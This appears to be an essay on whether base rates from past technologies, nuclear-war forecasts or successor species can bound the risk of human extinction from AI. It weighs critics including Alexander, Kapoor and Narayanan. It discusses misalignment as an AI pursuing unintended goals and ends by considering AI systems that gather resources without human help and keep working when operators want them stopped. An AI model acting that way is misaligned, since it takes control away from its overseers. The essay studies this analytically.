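The essay distinguishes nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, from catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It calls the risk of misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two skilled teams once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one.

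The AI Futures Project is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts and the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 100. This spread is a reason to put less weight on any single estimate, including reassuring ones.

Other critics deny that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that gradual effects, which the essay predicts, would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because institutions may take decades to adopt something unlike anything before it. AI can do the thinking itself, whereas earlier technologies helped people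 think or act.

The same critique describes people's tendency to treat the largest change they know of as the largest possible. It calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a man who has never seen a larger river takes a small one for mighty. Its example is the chess master David Levy, who won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

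The Lucretius problem is a good reason not to treat the worst case on record as a limit, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose AI is like the 24 technologies, so that each of the 25 is equally likely to prove the most harmful. AI then has a 1 in 25, or 4 percent, chance of being worse than all the others. Extinction would be worse than anything on record, so its probability would be at most 4 percent. But the critics reject the assumption that AI is like the other technologies, and without it the arithmetic gives no limit.

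The most recent exchange concerned lesser catastrophes. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the essay's account of slow effects on jobs but worried much more about cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly because AI systems develop abilities that their developers did not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that they had never relied on slow adoption to rule out misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how much society invests in its defences.

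They may be too hopeful about those defences, since they also say that governments have been reluctant to pay for them. But the argument does address the harm Thompson worries about, which a count of past extinctions would not.

### Inventions against successor species

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Unsure which argument Cowen intended, he suggested on Cowen's behalf that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0 percent. He countered that a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100 percent.

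Both counts use the threshold of extinction and differ only in the cases they include. The Jeffreys formula shows how much that matters.

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | About 100 | 0 | 0.5% |
| More intelligent successor species | About 12 | About 12 | 96% |

Alexander's own estimate for AI was 33 percent, and he did not defend the 100 percent. He was making fun of what members of the online forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's base rate with a more convenient one. In his view, anyone who offers a base rate has to explain why it is better than the alternatives, which is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

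The historical evidence for his dozen cases is weak. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared parts of East Africa for perhaps half a million years, which makes it less likely that one wiped out the other. In some cases the earlier population may have evolved into the later one. Neanderthals left genes in most people alive today, and researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed to their disappearance.

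If the two sides lowered the threshold to ten million deaths, the count for inventions would rise, but the count for successor species would probably drop to zero, since none of the species they replaced is likely to have had ten million members. The two sides would still disagree about whether AI is more like a tool or a new species.

Richards and colleagues dispute the species comparison without changing the threshold either. They say that intelligence does not decide which species survive. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction that killed about three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but not that intelligence is harmless. The example offers little reassurance, since the plants did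 the damage without deliberately competing with other species.

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and describe it as a tool that people can and should continue to control. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* disagrees, arguing that if people built conscious machine minds, they would be creating an intelligent form of life unlike any that humans have dealt with since the Neanderthals.

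Evidence about AI itself could help choose between these two classes. Electricity has no goals, and a railway stops when nobody runs it. The comparison with past inventions gets worse the more AI systems can pursue aims over long periods, get the resources they need without human help, and keep working when their operators want them to stop.
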